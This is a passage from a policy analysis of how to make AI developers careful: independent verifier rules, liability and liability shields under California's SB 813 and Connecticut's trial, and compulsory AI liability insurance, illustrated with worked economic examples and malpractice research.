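To address the shortage, the bill would let an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, who must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules, while the IVO remains responsible for the result. Developers would not need an IVO until a year after the department had licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. Because a single IVO is enough to start that year, every developer might end up depending on the same one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each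 year on the IVOs' capacity and on threats to their independence.

The shortage also affects only part of the work. Drawing out a model's hidden abilities takes rare skill, but much of the checking does not. A careful auditor with no background in machine learning might have caught Anthropic's miscounted survey answer or the gap in its filters. Desai similarly distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand attacks and model behaviour, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. A team could combine the two, and only the technical evaluators would have to come from the small pool of specialists.

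These replies answer the general case against independence rules, but not every version of it. For now, there may not be enough fully independent specialists for a rule that requires choosing among many of them at random. A more realistic rule would ban current financial ties, let former employees of other developers take part, and have a public body assign the teams. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute could supply some of the second opinions.

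### Which rules have been tried

The Gujarat trial supports having someone other than the party being checked choose and pay the verifier, and having others repeat some of the verifier's work. None of the three texts adopts this combination. A clearinghouse would come close if it assigned assessors, paid them from a compulsory fund, and had some of their work repeated. The trial concerned smoke measurements, so it applies to AI testing only by analogy. The analogy is weaker for repeat checks, because two honest evaluators of an AI model may get different results.

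The studies from around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave more mixed support for a ban on selling other services. The case for the ban is stronger where the verifier would sell the safeguard that its own report recommends. An IVO would have to prescribe corrections, so it could easily start selling them. The Commerce Department could prevent this with a short rule that would place little burden on developers, because they can buy safeguards elsewhere or build their own.

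Neither licensing alone nor competition is a good reason to trust verifiers. Gujarat's auditors also needed certificates, and vehicle inspectors in New York and Sweden became more lenient when drivers had more inspectors to choose from. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Verifiers could instead compete on price and quality for work that a public body assigns, which would preserve some of the benefits of a market without letting developers reward leniency.

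The other designs depend more on reasoning than on evidence. Sending a report to the government and the developer at the same time makes it harder to suppress, an argument that is persuasive without an experiment. It is much less clear whether the threat of losing a licence would make IVOs more careful or just make their lists of weaknesses longer. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes, which would remove one possible reason for them to be thorough.

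Only six companies signed the accord, so a trial on the scale of Gujarat's is impossible. The task force could still learn from the auditors those companies are about to hire. It could ask a second team to repeat part of each audit without seeing the first team's results, and publish how often the two teams disagreed and in whose favour.

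## Legal liability and insurance for AI harm

A developer that has to pay for the harm its models cause has another reason to be careful, whoever hires the verifier. Liability was the strongest remedy in the student experiments, but there software enforced it perfectly. A court can order a company to pay only after harm has happened and a victim has sued and won. Even then, the company may not have enough money.

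### How expected damages shrink

Under current American law, developers are generally liable only if they failed to take a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the harm, according to an essay in Noema. Few AI precautions are well established yet. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more favorable to victims because it applies strict liability to software and AI systems, which means victims need not prove fault.

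*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers who cannot pay all the damages they owe. An invented example shows how this problem combines with the difficulty of suing. Suppose a company's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $30 million a year would remove the danger. If harm occurs, there is a 60% chance that the victims sue and, if they do, a 50% chance that they win. The company has $8 billion in assets.

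| What the company expects | Expected damages per year |
|---|---|
| To pay for all the harm | $200 million |
| To face a lawsuit 60% of the time | $120 million |
| To lose half of those lawsuits | $60 million |
| To pay no more than the $8 billion it owns | $24 million |

For society, the safeguard is well worth its cost, but a company that cares only about the damages it would pay will not buy it. With only one of the three obstacles, the company would still have at least $80 million at stake, enough to make the safeguard worth buying. If the possible harm were $200 billion, the expected harm would be ten times as large, but the company would still expect to pay $24 million.

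Strict liability helps with the second obstacle, the difficulty of winning, but it can make the third worse. Suppose another safeguard costs $50 million and only halves the chance of the $20 billion harm, and victims always recover whatever the company owns. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the company's expected damages from $80 million to $40 million, so the company does not buy it. Under a negligence rule, a company that installs the safeguard owes nothing, so it saves $80 million and buys it. The negligence rule works only if the court knows that a careful company would have had the safeguard.

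Medical malpractice gives some idea of how rarely victims receive compensation. Kessler (1999), in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, reported that only 1 in 15 American patients injured by negligence were compensated, that claims took about four years to resolve, and that five-sixths of compensated cases showed no evidence of negligence. Doctors therefore have less reason to be careful than the size of the awards suggests. Victims of an AI-assisted attack might find it even harder to get compensation, because they may struggle to identify the model involved.

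### Who should be liable, and for how much

Honest advice and careful diagnosis may require different amounts of liability. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Liability in Expert Markets*, study an expert who may recommend the wrong treatment or put too little effort into the diagnosis. If the profits on the treatments are close enough, the expert will recommend honestly under a range of liabilities. Getting the expert to diagnose carefully requires a better-designed liability rule.

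For example, suppose half of all problems are serious, a seller earns 6 on the minor treatment and 3 on the major one, and a diagnosis takes effort she values at 1. If she expects to pay 4 in damages for undertreating a buyer, she will give the major treatment when she knows a problem is serious, because undertreating would leave her with 2 instead of 3. But she will not diagnose, because giving everyone the minor treatment earns her 4 on average after damages, while diagnosing earns her 3.5 after effort. If she expects to pay 6 instead, giving everyone the minor treatment earns her only 3, so she will diagnose.

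Now suppose competition reduces her profit on the minor treatment to 4. Careful diagnosis then earns 2.5, so she prefers to give everyone the major treatment and earn 3. *Efficient Liability in Expert Markets* finds more generally that price competition can make liability less effective, and that a minimum price or an obligation to serve customers can restore its effect. The example suggests that modest damages might stop an AI developer from ignoring a danger it knows about, but not give it enough reason to look for others.

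Many AI products are also used by professionals who could catch their mistakes. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask whether the law should hold the AI firm or the professional liable when, for example, a doctor relies on a false answer and harms a patient. The firm can invest in accuracy, which the doctor cannot see. The doctor can check the answer, but checking takes effort and doesn't always work. The doctor also loses some reputation if the patient is harmed.

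When a doctor uses an AI tool, making her liable for harm gives her the right incentive to check its output, but then the firm that makes the tool has no reason to invest in accuracy. If the firm is liable instead, it has the right incentive to invest, but the doctor has no reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues find that the doctor should be liable only when her checking is critical. Once the tool is accurate enough to do without checking, the firm should be liable, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

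Better technology can also increase harm by leading people to stop checking when they still should. Suppose the firm is liable, an error causes harm of 100 and damages the doctor's reputation by 40, and checking costs her 2 and catches every error. If the AI is wrong 6% of the time, she checks, because checking avoids an expected reputational loss of 2.4. If the error rate falls to 4%, checking avoids a loss of only 1.6, so she stops, and the expected harm to patients rises from zero to 4.

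This model is better suited to errors that a customer can notice than to deliberate misuse. A criminal who uses an AI system to attack a hospital has no reason to check its answers for the hospital's benefit, and probably cannot pay for the damage. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Hay and Spier, which found that it can be desirable to make manufacturers pay for whatever harm the users of their products cannot. Applied to AI, this rule would give developers a reason to keep dangerous abilities away from people who could not pay for the harm they cause.

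### When fear of lawsuits leads to too much care

Doctors who fear lawsuits may order tests and treatments that do patients little good, a practice known as defensive medicine. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Relative to other states, spending fell by 5% to 9% in states that directly limited malpractice liability, for example by capping damages. Deaths and complications hardly changed. The extra treatment doctors gave under legal pressure cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

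States that limit liability may differ from other states in many ways. Frakes and Gruber (2019) found a cleaner comparison in the US military, where active-duty patients can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital but not over treatment by military doctors on a base. Family members treated in either place can sue, which helps separate the effect of the law from other differences between the hospitals. Base hospital closures also moved many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

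NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarizes a study of military health care. Active-duty patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence that their health suffered. These results may not apply elsewhere, because military doctors are more likely to be on a salary and active-duty patients are healthier than most people.

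Other research contradicts the findings on spending. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* describes a study of nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005. Hospital spending on elderly patients did not change significantly, and spending on doctors' services rose by 4% to 5%. The estimated fall in spending after the 1980s reforms also shrank to almost nothing with more control variables. One possible explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits avoid risky procedures, so limiting liability leads them to perform more of them.

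The evidence that liability increases testing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases total spending. AI developers may be less prone than doctors to take excessive precautions. Kessler attributes defensive medicine largely to health insurance, which pays for most of the extra tests, whereas a developer pays for its own filters and loses customers if they block too much. A developer that can pass these costs on to its customers would behave more like a doctor.

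More AI testing would probably be welcome, but liability might not encourage it. A test that reveals a danger also creates a document that a victim's lawyer can show to a jury, so a developer might prefer not to run it. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) gives the argument for offering immunity to companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. In principle, a company that cannot be sued can safely be completely open about them.

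### Certificates that help in court

California considered offering strong protection from liability in exchange for certification. As drafted in March 2025, its bill SB 813 would have let private bodies designated by the state attorney general certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have defeated the victim's claim unless the misconduct was intentional.

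The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. If the software was certified, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The analysis also notes that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

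Legislators weakened and then removed the liability protection in SB 813, and the governor signed the bill without it on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes using a verifier voluntary and forbids payments that depend on the result. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a trial, ending in March 2031, with at most five verifiers.

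| Law or draft | Effect of an audit or certificate if a victim sues |
|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Defeats the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| SB 813, amended in spring 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care, but evidence can overturn this |
| SB 813, signed in September 2026 | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Evidence only on the harms or risks it covers |

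In Connecticut, a company cannot use its certificate to defend itself against state enforcement. It also loses the certificate's benefit in private lawsuits if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

A full shield removes a developer's reason to do anything the certificate does not require. Suppose a developer expects to pay for 12% of any harm, as in the first example, and could spend $5 million on an extra safeguard that prevents expected harm of $60 million. Without a shield, the developer buys the safeguard because it saves $7.2 million in expected damages. With a full shield, the safeguard saves the developer nothing. Even a certificate that served only as evidence could change the decision. If it halved the victims' chance of winning, the saving would fall to $3.6 million and the developer would not buy the safeguard.

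A liability shield weakens deterrence most for harms that a company can afford to pay for, because liability is effective at deterring those. Liability gives a company little incentive to prevent a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets. A shield limited to such disasters would therefore weaken deterrence less, although victims would lose their claim to the company's assets.

Connecticut's exceptions preserve some of the incentive for honest diagnosis, because a developer that hides a known danger from its verifier risks losing the certificate's benefit. They give developers less reason to search for unknown dangers, since a developer cannot hide a danger it has not found. Verifiers also propose their own definitions of acceptable risk, subject to state approval, so developers may prefer the verifier whose definition is easiest to meet.

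Without a shield from liability, developers may not bother to get certified. In January 2026, after legislators had removed that protection from SB 813, the trade group TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Requiring certification would solve this problem without reducing anyone's liability.

Connecticut must evaluate its trial by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. That is long enough to count how many companies take part, but probably too short to learn whether certified models cause fewer serious accidents.

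### Making the assessor risk its own money

Developers could instead be required to buy liability insurance. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in July, Weil (2026) argues that this would give the insurer a reason to assess risk accurately. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims, and one that overestimates it loses the customer to a cheaper rival. The proposal would not give developers immunity from liability.

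Under this proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess developers, or hire independent evaluators to do so, and could require developers to fix problems as a condition of cover. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as training a new frontier model or releasing its weights, would trigger a new assessment. Developers that were hard to evaluate would pay higher premiums, which would give developers a reason to be open.

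Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to strengthen a company's incentive to be careful if insurers can observe how careful it is, and weakens that incentive otherwise. Suppose the company in the first example must insure against the full $20 billion. Expected claims are $60 million a year without the safeguard and zero with it. An insurer that can see the safeguard will reduce the premium by about $60 million if the company installs it, so the company will spend the $30 million. If the insurer cannot see it, the premium is the same either way, and the company has even less reason to install the safeguard than when $24 million of its own money was at stake.

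Insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm, and malpractice insurance shows that this is a practical worry. Kessler reports that doctors' premiums did not depend strongly on their own records, so they may have borne little of the cost of the injuries they caused. Making the developer pay part of each claim, as Weil recommends, would help.

Insurance also solves only the problem of limited assets. The insurer pays only successful claims, and in the example victims still recover only 30% of the time. A $100 million safeguard that prevented $200 million of expected harm would save the insurer only $60 million in expected claims, so it would have no reason to insist on the safeguard. Mandatory insurance therefore needs liability law that makes it reasonably easy for real victims to win.

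### Insurers are backing away from AI

Few insurers seem eager to cover AI harm. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 American insurers filed this year to exclude AI from upcoming policies. State regulators have approved over 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A few specialists offer AI cover, but with limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI can reportedly get about $300 million of cover, which would pay for 1.5% of the harm in the example.

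A legal requirement to carry insurance would create demand for it, and insurers often exclude a new risk before they learn to cover it. They did this with cyberattacks, though CSIS says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Weil accepts that a developer might have to change course if it could not afford the premium. That is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger. But if insurers refuse to cover any developer because they cannot tell safe ones from dangerous ones, the requirement becomes a ban on all of them.

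Insurers have little experience from which to price AI risks. Weil points out that they insured satellites before any record of losses existed, and that they can charge more where they are unsure. Insurers could therefore set a price, but a price raised to cover uncertainty may be a poor guide to which developer is safer.

Insurers may also take a long time to discover that they have charged too little. Suppose an insurer covers five developers, each with a 1% chance of a large claim every year. There is a 60% chance that it pays no large claim in ten years, even if its assessments were careless. Developers will tend to choose whichever insurer is most optimistic, much as bond issuers shop for ratings. An optimistic insurer, unlike a rating agency, will eventually have to pay the claims it underpriced, but the managers who made the mistake may have left by then.

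Many customers may also suffer losses at the same time because they use the same model. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will almost never pay more than $200 million. If the losses all come from one shared model failing, there is a 1% chance that the insurer owes $10 billion. The expected payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive a year in which the model fails.

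No private insurer could cover the worst cases. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and concedes that premiums will not reflect the risk of a disaster that would bankrupt the insurer. He argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as tighter security and closer monitoring of AI agents, also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. This is plausible for a break-in that escalates, but less so for a danger that causes no small accidents first, such as help with a biological weapon.

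Some other tools could reach further:

- **Shared liability.** All frontier developers could pay towards a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear reactor operators do after an accident. Each would then have a reason to watch its rivals' safety.
- **Damages for near misses.** A court could charge a company for the catastrophe it nearly caused. If there were 20 near misses for every $20 billion disaster, charging $1 billion for each would cover the expected harm, and a company with $8 billion could pay. Courts would have to estimate how close each one came.
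- **Catastrophe bonds.** Investors put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue them. The money is already set aside, so nobody has to collect it from a bankrupt company.

A government backstop for extreme losses, as the United States has for terrorism, would make insurers more willing to offer cover. It would also reduce the money they risk, which would weaken their incentive to assess the largest dangers carefully. CSIS recommends preparing such a backstop and introducing it in stages. It also recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed verifiers who can tell insurers whether a customer's safeguards exist. On this view, insurers would rely on independent verifiers rather than replace them. Weil's proposal also allows insurers to hire such verifiers.

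### When the insurer also sells the certificate

Insurers have a long record of setting safety standards. Fire insurers lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings, so they backed the laboratory, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks the tests still work because the people who buy electrical goods are usually the ones at risk, which is often untrue of frontier AI.

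An AI insurer that charges for certification may therefore have mixed incentives. Suppose it would earn $1 million for certifying a careless developer and provides $50 million of cover. Certifying the developer raises the chance of a full claim from 1% to 5%, which adds $2 million to the expected cost, so the insurer should refuse. But if it has transferred 80% of the risk to other insurers, at a price that does not depend on how strict it is, its expected cost rises by only $400,000. It then gains by certifying the developer, much like an auditor paid by the client.

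An insurer that also sells safeguards can demand more protection than the danger warrants. A developer that must have insurance to operate cannot easily refuse a monitoring product that the insurer requires for cover. Competition between insurers would limit this, but only a few may be willing to cover a frontier developer. A mandatory insurance law could require the insurer to keep a substantial share of each risk and let developers buy any required safeguard from someone else.
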